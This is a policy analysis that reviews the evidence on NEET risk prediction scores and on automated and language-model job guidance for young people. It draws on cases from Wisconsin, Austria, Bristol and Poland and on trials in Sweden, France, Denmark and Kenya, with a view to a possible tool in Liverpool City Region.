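The strongest argument for prediction is that it could find young people whom no service is helping. Wajid Shafiq, chief executive of Xantura, a software company that sells data tools to councils, made this argument in response to the 2020 study. He cited the then children's commissioner, Anne Longfield, who said that 2.3 million children in England had a vulnerable family background, far more than children's services were supporting. Many of those children may not need a service, but staff can't look closely at every pupil, and a score based on records can at least cover everyone on a school roll.

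Experience with the checklists is mixed. In one council that the Youth Futures Foundation looked at, schools that tried a new version said it picked out pupils who had been "flying under the radar" while staff concentrated on others. These overlooked pupils were often still attending and doing reasonably well. In another area, a school careers lead said the tool mostly flagged pupils they had already identified.

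A model can have this problem even when its precision is high. In Addario and colleagues' data, 71 per cent of pupils with severe or multiple learning difficulties had a year-long NEET spell, as did 52 per cent of those who had been in care. A model that flags these pupils will often be right, but most of them already have a special needs plan or a social worker. The partners should count how many correct flags are new to staff. They could ask each head of year to list the pupils they are worried about before seeing the scores, then track the pupils on each list.

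School records also contain few warning signs for many of the people who become NEET later. Roughly half of those in the English study had at least five GCSEs at grades A* to C, and about a fifth had five that included both English and maths. Most would have had low risk scores at 16. A forecast made at school would probably miss someone with good results who leaves university at 20 and moves back in with their parents, and no service would know about them.

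For this group, searching for people missing from current records is more promising than forecasting. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' argument supports starting with that search, because services have almost no way of finding these people now and even a crude list could be a large improvement. A model could then help decide whom to contact first. Mulgund, Humphries and colleagues tried something similar in *Predicting Students at Risk of Becoming NEET*. The council they worked for did not know what more than 5 per cent of its school leavers were doing, so they set out to estimate which of those leavers were likely to be NEET.

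### Why an accurate score may not help anyone

A perfect model would flag all 800 pupils in the invented example. If the advisers' calls then made no difference, 800 young people would still be out of work and education. Tests on past records can't show whether the calls help, because they measure only whether the forecast was right.

The people at highest risk are not always those whom an adviser can help most. A pupil with a 70 per cent risk may need years of medical treatment, while one with a 25 per cent risk may only need someone to find a course that starts in January. One council tried to allow for this by adding to its checklist the range of attendance rates it had seen among the young people who engaged best with its support. This is sensible, but those who engage most readily may be the ones who would have managed without help.

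A score's accuracy becomes harder to interpret once advisers act on it. Suppose they call the 1,000 flagged pupils in the example and keep in college 100 of the 320 who would otherwise have become NEET. Only 220 flagged pupils then become NEET, so precision falls from 32 to 22 per cent because the calls worked. Analysts who retrained the model on these results might wrongly conclude that the warning signs had become less important.

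Figures on school leavers can't show whether a prediction tool works without a proper comparison. One council with a checklist reported that 98 or 99 per cent of its Year 11 leavers were in a "positive outcome" by November, but most of them would have been without the checklist. A respondent in another area said a rise in NEET numbers there had more to do with a shortage of local jobs. That rise would have made even a useful tool look ineffective.

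To find out whether the calls help, the partners could compare pupils just above the cut-off with those just below it, who have almost the same risk but don't get a call. With 200 pupils in each group and a NEET rate of about 20 per cent, they could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 11 percentage points, which would be an unusually large effect for a phone call. To detect a smaller one, the six councils would have to combine their pupils in one study and agree on a single cut-off before the calls began.

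## What happened where public services used risk scores

Researchers in the United States have compared pupils just above and just below a risk-score cut-off. Their records came from Wisconsin, where schools used risk scores for more than a decade. The Liverpool partners could make the same comparison.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave public schools scores from 0 to 100 that estimated how likely pupils were to finish high school on time. It scored pupils in the years before and at the start of high school, using more than 40 facts, including attendance, suspensions, test results, race and family income. Most pupils who drop out do so in the last two years of school but show signs much earlier. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* promised schools a better chance of stepping in early.

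The department also sorted pupils into three categories and advised schools to deal first with those at "high risk", about 11 per cent each year. Schools did not have to follow this advice. About two-thirds of districts looked at the scores at least once a year.

The scores sorted pupils well by how likely they were to graduate on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among about 215,000 pupils, 97 per cent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and just under 70 per cent of the high-risk group. But these figures can't show whether the warnings helped pupils.

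To find out, the researchers compared pupils just either side of the department's cutoff for "high risk". The department added a margin of error, usually about 3 points, to each pupil's score and applied the label if the total was below 78.5. With a 3-point margin, a pupil who scored 75.4 was "high risk" and one who scored 75.6 was "moderate", although their prospects were almost identical. If pupils just inside the high-risk group graduated more often than those just outside it, the label had probably led to something that helped them.

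Perdomo and colleagues studied 1,888 pupils within one point of this cut-off, in districts that used the system. They fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. The "high risk" label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, about the difference between a school in the bottom half of the state's rankings and one near the top. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of almost 12, so the label may have helped a lot or not at all. The gap between the low and moderate categories was smaller and just as uncertain.

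Liverpool would find it harder to get a clear answer this way. The Wisconsin data was too small to give one, even though it covered more pupils than 13 of Liverpool City Region's year groups combined.

The comparison also measures only the label's effect on pupils near the cut-off, so it provides little evidence about a pupil with a score of 30, who might need much more help. If a counsellor read the whole list and helped labelled and unlabelled pupils equally, the gap between them would be zero even if the list was useful. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. Even a clear gain would therefore not have shown other schools what to copy.

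The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the risk scores on 12 October 2023. In its letter to school districts, it called this a pause while it looked for tools that better met the needs of staff and pupils, and advised schools to use local data in the meantime.

### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They built one model from facts about schools and districts, such as average test results and local incomes, and another that added facts about each pupil. They then compared the 11 per cent of pupils that each model ranked lowest. Of the pupils selected using individual records, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those selected without them.

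The individual model therefore found about seven more future dropouts in every hundred pupils flagged. The researchers argue that this hardly matters, because help that raises a pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points should produce about five more graduates per 100 pupils in either group. This assumes that the help works equally well for both groups. It might work better for the group chosen by school, who had higher attendance and test scores and so may have been closer to graduating.

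Choosing by school also needs far less personal data, and the money can pay for smaller classes as well as help for individuals. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that investigates technology, that this approach was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Its main weakness is that it overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools.

This approach works in Wisconsin because the state is so segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of all dropouts, and the researchers warn against assuming the same elsewhere. The six Liverpool City Region councils have more similar NEET rates, but differences between individual schools may be much larger. The partners could check this with existing national data before they link any new records.

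### Austria's plan to sort jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, designed a score to decide how much help each unemployed person should get. The score was based on the person's age, sex, nationality, education, health, care duties, occupation, work history and time out of work, as well as the local job market. Staff began testing it in late 2018, and the AMS planned to use it nationwide from January 2021.

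The software estimated each person's chance of working for three of the next seven months and for six of the next 24 months. People with at least a 66 per cent chance on the first forecast went into a high group, those with less than a 25 per cent chance on the second went into a low group, and everyone else went into a middle group. The AMS wanted to concentrate its expensive training and support on the middle group because it assumed that the high group would find work without help and that the low group would benefit too little.

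The model's treatment of women caused a public row. In an example that the AMS published, being female took 0.14 off the sum used to make the forecast, and care duties counted against women but not men. The head of the AMS replied that caring had little effect on men's job prospects and that the model reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* argues that accuracy does not justify the model if the agency then gives less help to people whom employers already treat unfairly. This would worsen their prospects, and the next version of the model would be trained on the results.

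A deduction could also lead to more help. If a man had a 67 per cent chance of finding work, an otherwise identical woman would have about a 64 per cent chance. That would move her from the high group to the middle group, where the AMS planned to offer more support. Near the lower cut-off, a similar deduction would have moved her out of the middle group, and she would have lost that support.

Under-25s had some protection, because the AMS moved anyone in that age group with a low forecast into the middle group. But the model could still wrongly classify a young person as able to find work without help. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the model from its published weights and tested it on about 200 young jobseekers in Vienna. Its forecasts were correct for 67 per cent of them. Only about a third of them found work that lasted three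 months, so an agency that offered help to everyone would have been right about as often.

In this group, the errors hurt women in a way that people in the public row had not anticipated. The model put roughly a fifth of the women in the high group and hardly any of the men. Among people who did not find lasting work, it was 19 percentage points more likely to wrongly classify a woman than a man as needing no help. Only about 20 people in the test landed in the high group, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Engineers can't tell from a single weight which group a score will disadvantage, so they have to test the whole system, including what each category entitles people to.

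Austria's data protection authority banned the score in August 2020. The public employment service (AMS) won its first appeal that December but lost the next round in 2023. It won again on 1 September 2025, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

Much of the case depended on whether advisers really made the decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reported the safeguards that convinced the judges. Advisers interviewed each person before assessing them, could see an explanation of the category and had to change the category if they disagreed. The software could not reverse their changes, and offices monitored how often advisers made them. But the AMS had never used the score nationwide, so the court had no evidence of how advisers would behave after years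 of routine use.

Eurofound wrote that the ruling supports the tool's continued use, but the tool no longer exists. After the 2020 ban, the AMS had to delete its data and almost everything it had developed, at a cost of about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. AMS head Johannes Kopf said the agency would not revive the project and that anyone starting today would probably use AI instead. The Liverpool partners have promised to settle the legal questions before they use personal data, which should spare them a similar loss.

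### Bristol's database and its scores

Bristol's Think Family Database is the closest English example to what Liverpool might build. It combines 35 sets of records about children, from sources including schools, housing services, the police and the benefits system, according to *Predictive analytics*, from the national inquiry into child sexual abuse (IICSA). The council used the database to score children's risk of sexual exploitation, criminal exploitation and becoming NEET. The Bristol Cable (2021), a local news outlet, reported that about 450 staff had access to the database and that the scores, from 1 to 100, appeared beside information from the family's files.

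The Bristol Cable (2026) reported that a review found the database could lead to "timelier responses" by child protection staff but called the risk models its "weakest element". Staff said that girls they knew to be victims of criminal exploitation did not come up in the results, and that some victims of sexual exploitation had lower scores than people involved in burglary. One employee would not mention a score in a meeting because they lacked confidence in it. On this evidence, staff gained more from seeing the combined records than from the risk scores.

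Bristol City Council has kept its NEET model. The Bristol Cable (2026) reported that Christine Townsend, who chairs the council's children's committee, said in January 2026 that Bristol no longer used predictive analytics for anything else. The team that supports school leavers uses the model, which draws on attendance, exam results and signs of vulnerability. The council's *Insight Bristol* promises that the analysis does not replace professional judgement, and ministers have made a similar promise in Liverpool.

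In August 2025 a council officer told the committee that the data showed 373 15-year-olds were at risk, according to ChopsyBaby, a local website for families. Without a similar group who got no extra help to compare them with, the council can't tell how much difference its support makes.

Cornwall has also built a NEET score, which weights attendance, exclusions, time in care, special educational needs and other facts. Cornwall Council's *Development of a Risk of NEET Indicator (RONI) model* explains that the council's analysts used anonymised data. i.AI could also begin with anonymised data.

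### Whether staff follow, ignore or correct a score

Poland's job centres also had a human in charge, but this made little difference. From 2014 to 2019, staff interviewed unemployed people at a computer and chose from set answers, including a list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work. According to GISWatch, each answer or personal detail scored between 0 and 8 points, and the total put the person in one of three profiles. The profile determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a German research institute, 2 per cent of people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

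Staff at Polish job centres could change the profile the computer gave a job seeker but "hardly ever" did, according to research by Niklas and colleagues (2015) cited in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*. Trust in the system does not seem to be the reason. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reported that, in a government evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted to change the system. Staff may simply have found it quicker to accept the profile than to change it.

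Unemployed people had few ways to challenge the result. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group that studied figures from 100 job centres, asked the government to give people a right of appeal. Poland's human rights commissioner took the rules to the Constitutional Tribunal, mainly because parliament had not specified in law which data the tool could use. The government then scrapped the system.

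In other places, staff did not always act on the information they were given. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) describes a large field experiment in Swiss employment offices (Behncke and colleagues, 2009), where access to statistical advice did not significantly change what caseworkers did. It also describes an experiment in Amsterdam (Bolhaar and colleagues, 2020), where caseworkers varied widely in which programmes they chose for people, and learning which programmes worked best did not lead them to use those more.

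Even with a promise that professionals will always decide, outcomes can therefore differ widely. In Poland the computer's profile effectively determined the decision, while in Switzerland the software's advice had practically no effect. The difference may be due to what the software controlled. Polish staff had to act to change a profile the system had already assigned, whereas Swiss caseworkers could carry on as before. A Liverpool adviser with a list already sorted by risk would be closer to the Polish position.

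Staff can correct a score only if they have time to look into it. The AMS expected its advisers to explain the category to each person, discuss it and give reasons for any change, although it had bought the system partly to save time. The developers also called the score a "second opinion", which meant that advisers had to form their own judgment first.

It is much less clear whether corrections improve results. Eppel and colleagues report that Van den Berg and colleagues (2023) compared jobseekers' own forecasts of whether they would find work with those of caseworkers and a machine-learning model. None was consistently the most informative, and combining all three looked most promising. This suggests that caseworkers can add something to a score, but it doesn't show that they overrule it in the right cases.

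Lechner and Smith (2007) estimated that Swiss caseworkers' choices of programme led to roughly the same employment rates as choosing at random. Statistical rules that picked the programme with the largest expected benefit for each person did significantly better. The estimate comes from past records, so it doesn't show what would happen if caseworkers had to follow such rules.

Liverpool could collect better evidence cheaply. If advisers logged every change they made and why, analysts could compare people whom advisers moved up the list with others who had the same original score. If those moved up became NEET more often, the advisers had probably noticed a real risk. However, people higher on the list would also get more help, which could hide the difference. Analysts could reduce this problem by asking advisers to record some changes without acting on them immediately, when a short delay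 would do no harm.

### Unequal errors, stigma and sanctions

Wisconsin's scores treated pupils of different races unequally in two ways. About 94 per cent of white pupils graduated on time in 2019/20, compared with 75 per cent of black pupils, so an accurate score would label black pupils "high risk" more often. But the scores, where lower meant higher risk, also exaggerated the risk for white pupils more than for others. In groups where 80 per cent of pupils graduated, white pupils scored around 35 and non-white pupils around 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the white pupils first, although both groups needed help equally.

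Non-white pupils could therefore be given the label more often and still wait longer for help. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation rates. Analysts can reduce such errors. In the Austrian test, most of the methods Achterhold and colleagues tried narrowed the gap between men and women, some with little loss of accuracy. Some of these methods set a different cut-off for each sex, and a British public body would need legal advice before using them.

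In Poland, single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be put in the third profile, which was for those judged furthest from work. In practice, this reduced their chance of getting help. This problem is separate from profiling being less accurate for some groups, because the job centre would have offered less help to the people who needed it most even if it had profiled them correctly.

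Two black students from Wisconsin wrote in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that calling pupils "high risk" targeted students of color and discouraged those already struggling. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction stigmatises pupils no matter how accurate it is, because it continues a long history of treating "the dropout" as a type of person.

The graduation results provide some evidence against serious harm, at least near the cut-off. If the label had badly damaged pupils' prospects, those just inside the high-risk group should have graduated less often than those just outside it. The data make a fall of more than about 2 points unlikely. But help from the school could have hidden some harm, and graduation rates don't measure whether pupils felt humiliated. Many pupils were surprised to learn that the system existed, so any stigma may have come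 mostly through teachers' expectations. Schools could reduce that risk by showing the score only to the person who arranges support.

Benefit sanctions are a more remote danger in most of these cases. Wisconsin's score had nothing to do with benefits, and the main complaint in Austria and Poland was that people would lose help. But in Kentucky, officials used a score to choose which unemployed people had to attend early employment and training services. If the government adopts Milburn's youth allowance, with its duty to accept help, and advisers use a risk score to decide whom to call first, the people they call first could also be the first at risk of losing money.

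### Whether scores led to earlier or fairer help

The best evidence that early warnings can help comes from trials in American schools. The US Department of Education began one in 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, and randomly chose about half of the schools to introduce a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with low average grades, while *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) says the trial showed that warnings can also reduce course failure. Mac Iver and colleagues (2019) reached similar conclusions in a two-year trial with 41 schools. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether more pupils graduated.

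Kentucky's results were more encouraging. Eppel and colleagues report that Black and colleagues (2003) found the early compulsory services reduced the time people spent on benefits and raised their average earnings. But people with higher risk scores did not consistently gain more than people with lower ones, so the score was a poor guide to who would benefit most.

Austria planned to use its score to move money from the low group to the middle group, aiming to make fairer and more efficient use of scarce help. Eppel and colleagues tested the reasoning behind this plan. They worked out which group each jobseeker from 2014 to 2017 would have been in, then compared people who joined a programme with similar people who did not. Wage subsidies and publicly funded jobs helped the low group more than the middle group. Training was generally no more effective for the middle group than for the low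 group, with the possible exception of courses from outside providers. The planned shift would probably have wasted some of the money.

Eppel and colleagues matched people on their records, so they could have missed differences such as motivation. If the people who joined the programmes were more motivated, the benefits would look larger than they were. The comparison between the low and middle groups would still hold if the benefits were overstated about equally in both.

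The study also found large differences within each group, so three categories were too crude to show who would benefit from which programme. To estimate that in Liverpool, i.AI's engineers would need records of who received which help and what happened to them afterwards.

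## Experiments on automated job advice

Researchers have stronger evidence about software that suggests jobs than about risk scores. Employment services in Sweden, France and Denmark have run experiments with tens or hundreds of thousands of people. They showed job suggestions to a randomly chosen group and compared how many of them found work with how many did in a group that saw none.

### How a recommender chooses jobs

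A job recommender starts with a profile of the person and a list of vacancies or occupations. It scores how well each one fits the profile and shows the few with the highest scores. Most of the design work is deciding what counts as a good fit.

One method uses ordinary labour market statistics. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, tested a tool that asked people which occupation they wanted. It then listed the occupations that people in that occupation most often move into and those that need similar skills, and searched for local vacancies in all of them.

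Sweden's public employment service used clicks instead. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, describe the recommender they built for its job board. If people who open the same adverts as a jobseeker also open one that she has not seen, the software suggests it to her. It gives each person and each vacancy 128 numbers, and calculates the fit between them as

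x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₁₂₈y₁₂₈

where the x's belong to the person and the y's to the vacancy. The software adjusts all these numbers until the fit is high where a person opened an advert and low for most other pairs. In an invented example with only two numbers each, a jobseeker with 0.9 and 0.2 would score 0.74 with a care job at 0.8 and 0.1, but 0.27 with a warehouse job at 0.1 and 0.9. The care job would come first. The numbers have no labels, so an adviser could not easily explain to a young person why a job was on the list.

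The Swedish researchers used only click data, partly for legal reasons. European data protection law is usually read as barring the service from using its employment and unemployment registers for everyday recommendations, although the researchers could use them to evaluate the results. The Liverpool partners could avoid much of this problem by asking users about their experience instead of looking it up.

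A good fit can also mean a job the person would like or one they have a realistic chance of getting. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes Compass, a guidance tool from the non-profit Tabiya that multiplies how much a person would like a job by their chance of getting it. Suppose a young man rates a job in a recording studio at 0.9 and has a 5 per cent chance of getting it, while he rates a job in a phone shop at 0.6 and has a 20 per cent chance. The studio scores 0.045 and the shop 0.12, so the tool would suggest the shop first. Whether the shop should come first is partly a question of values, and a good tool would let him see both jobs.

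*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two field experiments in which French researchers compared several measures of fit between jobseekers and jobs. They planned to give each jobseeker ten suggestions, but one measure left 15 per cent of people with none and almost half with fewer than ten. A simpler approximation of that measure always produced ten. Strict matching could also leave young people in Liverpool with few or no suggestions, especially school leavers with few qualifications. Only about a fifth of the 250,000 people invited agreed to take part. Everyone who did received suggestions, so the experiments can't show whether any measure was better than no advice.

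### What a language model adds and where it can mislead

A large language model can help most with the profile. Someone who has never had a job will leave the "previous jobs" section of a form blank. In a conversation, the same person might mention that she looks after her younger brothers and does the accounts for her uncle's café, and the model could turn this into a list of skills for the recommender.

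The model is less reliable as a source of facts, partly because its training data end at a certain date. If a college raised its entry requirement for an electrician's course after that date, the model might give the old one. If someone asks for jobs in Huyton and the model has no access to current adverts, it might make up a vacancy with a plausible employer, wage and closing date.

Conventional recommenders go out of date too. The Swedish team retrained theirs daily and removed suggestions for jobs employers had stopped advertising. A language-model tool could also stay current if ordinary software chose vacancies from a live list and the model only discussed them. It should link each suggestion to the original advert, because the model could still get the hours or required qualifications wrong.

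The Learning Agency's *If AI Is Guiding Career Decisions, It Needs Better Data* reports that American parents and students find chatbots more reassuring than human counsellors, partly because chatbots are always available. But people who feel reassured may be less likely to check an answer. Before any young person uses its tool, i.AI could ask the tool several hundred questions about local courses and compare the answers with what the colleges say.

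### What happened when jobseekers received suggestions

Belot and colleagues recruited 300 people from Edinburgh's job centres to search for real vacancies in a computer room once a week for 12 weeks. Everyone used an ordinary search page for the first three weeks, and half could then switch to the page with suggested occupations. This half considered a wider range of jobs and got 44 per cent more interviews. The gains went mainly to people who had been searching in only a few occupations, particularly if they had been unemployed for more than 80 days. Those who had already been searching in many occupations narrowed their search and did not get noticeably more interviews.

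The researchers found no sign that more people got jobs. Too few participants found work during the trial for it to detect a realistic improvement, but employers may also have been less willing to hire people from other occupations after meeting them. The same team, Belot, Kircher and Muller, later tested suggestions on long-term unemployed people in the UK. *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* reports positive effects on finding a stable job and on earnings, which were statistically significant among people who searched on the site at least once.

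The Swedish trial was large enough to detect small effects on employment. It covered 1.9 million users of the job board, and the researchers could look up the earnings of about 245,000 of them. Among those who saw no suggestions, 60.5 per cent had some paid work in the following months. Suggestions raised this by 0.4 percentage points. Users applied for suggested jobs 31 per cent more often, but mostly in place of other jobs, so their total number of applications hardly changed.

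Suggesting a vacancy to someone made them about 10 per cent more likely to end up working for that employer, and the effect was twice as large for young people. Young people's overall employment did not necessarily rise by twice as much, since some of them would otherwise have found work elsewhere.

If the national split between unemployed and inactive people applies in Liverpool City Region, about 8,400 of its roughly 22,000 NEET young people are unemployed. A gain as large as Sweden's would put about 33 more of them in work. The partners could not detect this in a local trial, because even if all 8,400 took part, they could reliably detect only a gain of at least about 3 percentage points. They could count interviews instead, but the Edinburgh results show that interviews can increase without any visible change in jobs.

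*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with La Bonne Boîte, a French public website that uses past hiring records to predict which employers will recruit soon, even if they have not advertised. The researchers emailed about 500,000 jobseekers links to a few employers each and compared these jobseekers with 300,000 others. The emails increased the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1 per cent.

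An application to an employer the software chose was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one to the average employer on the site. But the emails raised the application rate by only about 1 percentage point, to roughly 7 per cent, and one in 143 of the extra applications led to a job.

*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with about 92,000 people on unemployment benefit in Denmark, who must log in to the employment service's website at least once a week. The advice appeared on the first page they saw. Some saw how many vacancies there were in the occupations they wanted, some saw alternative occupations, some saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the site. In areas where fewer than half of jobseekers got advice, either kind of advice on its own raised working hours and earnings by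 8.5 to 9.5 per cent over the following year, but the gain disappeared in areas where more than three-quarters got it.

Bob Emploi, a French website, gave personalised coaching on how to look for work. It did not list vacancies, as its evaluators explained on VoxEU, an economics site. Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?*, randomly encouraged just over half of 212,277 jobseekers to use it. This increased use by 27 percentage points, and users felt better supported, but their employment did not improve over the next 18 months. The researchers found no effect in any subgroup, and their estimates were precise. They suggest combining coaching with specific job recommendations. A user survey could mislead Liverpool's partners about how well their tool works, because people can like a service that does not help them find work.

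Suggestions may also help in ways that their designers did not intend. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) describes another French trial, in which jobseekers who were pessimistic about their prospects largely ignored the occupations suggested to them, yet more of them found work, often on fixed-term contracts. Hearing from the employment service may have encouraged them to keep looking, in which case a text message from an adviser might have worked as well.

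### Trials of language-model guidance

Trials of chatbot career guidance have so far mostly measured participants' feelings and plans over a few weeks. FE News' *Why We Need Better Evidence* notes that very little evidence on AI tools for education and employment covers more than whether they are practical and acceptable. The Nuffield Foundation has funded a project at the University of Warwick to help fill this gap.

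In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 people to a career coach based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, a written questionnaire on similar topics, or no support. Two weeks later, people who had used the coach had made more progress towards their goals than those who got no support. The researchers attribute this to feeling accountable to someone. In *Putting AI into career coaching*, Ebner, Hofer and colleagues (2026) tested a scripted coaching chatbot with 82 people and found that it reduced negative feelings over three weeks.

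In another trial, by Soh and colleagues, students and later a wider group recruited online spent four days thinking about their careers, either in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o or in an online journal. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports that those who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans. This could help a 17-year-old who is about to start the wrong course but harm one who has finally settled on an apprenticeship. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may affect people differently.

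The Kenyan trial of Compass will provide much more relevant evidence. Researchers randomly divided about 4,000 young jobseekers into four equal groups, which get help from a human mentor, Compass, both or neither. The mentors come from the same communities as the young people and offer up to six half-hour sessions. In the combined group, the mentor also receives an AI-written profile of the young person's skills and preferences and a ranked list of recommendations, but can't read the young person's conversation with Compass. i.AI could build something similar for Liverpool's advisers.

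The researchers will measure employment, earnings and how well jobs match people's preferences six to nine months later. They had scheduled the guidance to end in September 2026, so results could arrive while i.AI is still working in Liverpool. Their test of whether a mentor and Compass work better together is exploratory, because the trial could miss a modest difference. Caseworkers in Switzerland and Amsterdam often failed to act on statistical advice, so the profile may make little difference to what mentors do. Kenya's job market, with its many informal jobs, is also very different from Merseyside's.

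A South African trial is testing Compass with unemployed people aged 18 to 35. *AI-supported Skills Elicitation, Personalized Information, and Youth Unemployment in South Africa* (Baier, Meyer and Shinde, 2025) describes the trial, which offers half of them an AI conversation that draws out their experience, including informal work, and produces a CV. In July the researchers moved the trial's end date to 30 November 2026 (AEA RCT Registry, 2026). *Using Generative AI Well* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a Swiss trial in which researchers are randomly choosing schools where pupils will learn to use AI well in apprenticeship applications. That trial runs until the end of 2028.

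*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI matching raised employment among refugees. Because the trial was double-blind, neither the participants nor the people dealing with them knew who was in which group, so the result can't depend on anyone's enthusiasm for AI. A guidance tool, by contrast, works only if the young person or the adviser acts on its suggestions.

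### When one person's job costs another person theirs

In an ordinary trial, displacement can make job advice look more effective than it is, because people who receive advice may do better than their neighbours partly by taking jobs the neighbours would have got.

Suppose an area has 1,000 jobseekers and half of them receive advice. Of those who do, 35 per cent find work, against 28 per cent of the rest. In similar areas where nobody gets advice, 30 per cent of jobseekers find work. Compared with those areas, the advice seems to have led to 15 extra jobs. Comparing only the two groups within the area, which differ by 7 percentage points, would suggest 35.

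| Group | People | Found work | Would have found work without the advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised | 500 | 175 | 150 | +25 |
| Not advised | 500 | 140 | 150 | −10 |
| Whole area | 1,000 | 315 | 300 | +15 |

The net gain is 15 jobs, or 1.5 percentage points across the whole area. A trial that only compared advised people with their unadvised neighbours would count the ten jobs the neighbours lost as a benefit of the advice. If the advice cost £100 a person, the trial would put the cost of each extra job at about £1,430, when the true cost would be about £3,330.

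To measure displacement, researchers need areas where nobody gets help. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues studied a French programme for young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. In each of 235 areas, they randomly decided whether to offer help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible young people, then chose the individuals at random.

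After eight months, young people who had been offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who had not. But those not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than similar young people in areas without the programme, so the net gain was only about 0.4 points. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme created very few jobs for its cost.

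The estimate of displacement is uncertain because the 2.1-point loss was only borderline statistically significant, and the researchers could not show that it grew as more people in an area received help. Losses were larger where jobs were scarce and where graduates competed mainly with one another. In Liverpool City Region, displacement would therefore probably be worst in the places with the fewest vacancies.

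In Denmark, some jobseekers who received advice lost out to others who had also received it. The software gave similar people similar suggestions, so in areas where most jobseekers used it, they competed for the same jobs. People without advice did no worse, and may have done slightly better because they faced less competition. Le Barbanchon and colleagues found little displacement in Sweden, perhaps because their software gave each person a different list and left out the most popular adverts. However, the software's overall effect was so small that any displacement would have been hard to detect.

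i.AI could copy the Swedish precaution and limit how many people see each vacancy. It could not repeat the French experiment with only six councils. Even introducing the tool in three councils first would not fully solve the problem, because people commute across council boundaries. If a Knowsley resident with the tool got a job in Liverpool that would otherwise have gone to someone from St Helens, a comparison of the two councils would overstate the benefit.

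Some displacement may be worth accepting, because a young person who has been out of work for two years may gain more from a job than someone who would soon find another. In that case, the partners should aim the tool at people who have been NEET for a long time, and should not count every job they get as an increase in total employment.

### How personal support compares

A dedicated caseworker was supposed to meet each of the French graduates at least once a week, look for suitable jobs and keep helping for six months after they started work. Each caseworker had 30 jobseekers instead of the usual 120, according to the slides for Crepon, Duflo and colleagues' *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012). The private agencies that ran the programme could earn €1,600 to €2,100 for each person who found a lasting job.

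Only about a third of those offered this help enrolled. If the offer made no difference to the rest, the 2.5-point gap implies that enrolling raised a person's chance of a stable job by about 7.5 points compared with their neighbours, before allowing for displacement. The gain faded over time.

Participants in Britain's New Deal for young unemployed people met a personal adviser every two weeks. Belot and colleagues note that its evaluators found a significant effect but could not tell whether the help or the pressure to look for work had caused it. The evaluators compared areas with and without the programme and found no significant displacement, according to Crépon and colleagues.

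Support from people who are not professional advisers can also work. In *Online Buddies for Job Seekers*, de Koning, Muller and colleagues (2026) used a website to connect unemployed people with former jobseekers who had changed occupation. After 13 to 18 months, those with access were 6 percentage points more likely to be in work, and the benefit went mainly to the long-term unemployed. Alfonsi, Namubiru and Spaziani studied mentoring for students entering work in Uganda. Mentored students accepted lower pay in their first jobs but were earning more than the others within a year, because the mentors had corrected their over-optimism about starting wages and encouraged them to persist.

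The trials measured different outcomes over different periods, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Help | Who received it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested occupations, Edinburgh | Adult jobseekers | 44% more interviews, no sign of more jobs |
| Suggested vacancies, Sweden | Registered jobseekers | 0.4 points more in work |
| Emails naming employers, France | Registered jobseekers | 1% rise in the rate of finding short-term jobs |
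| Online advice, Denmark | People on unemployment benefit | 8.5–9.5% more hours and earnings where few got it, nothing where most did |
| Coaching website, France | Registered jobseekers | No effect on employment |
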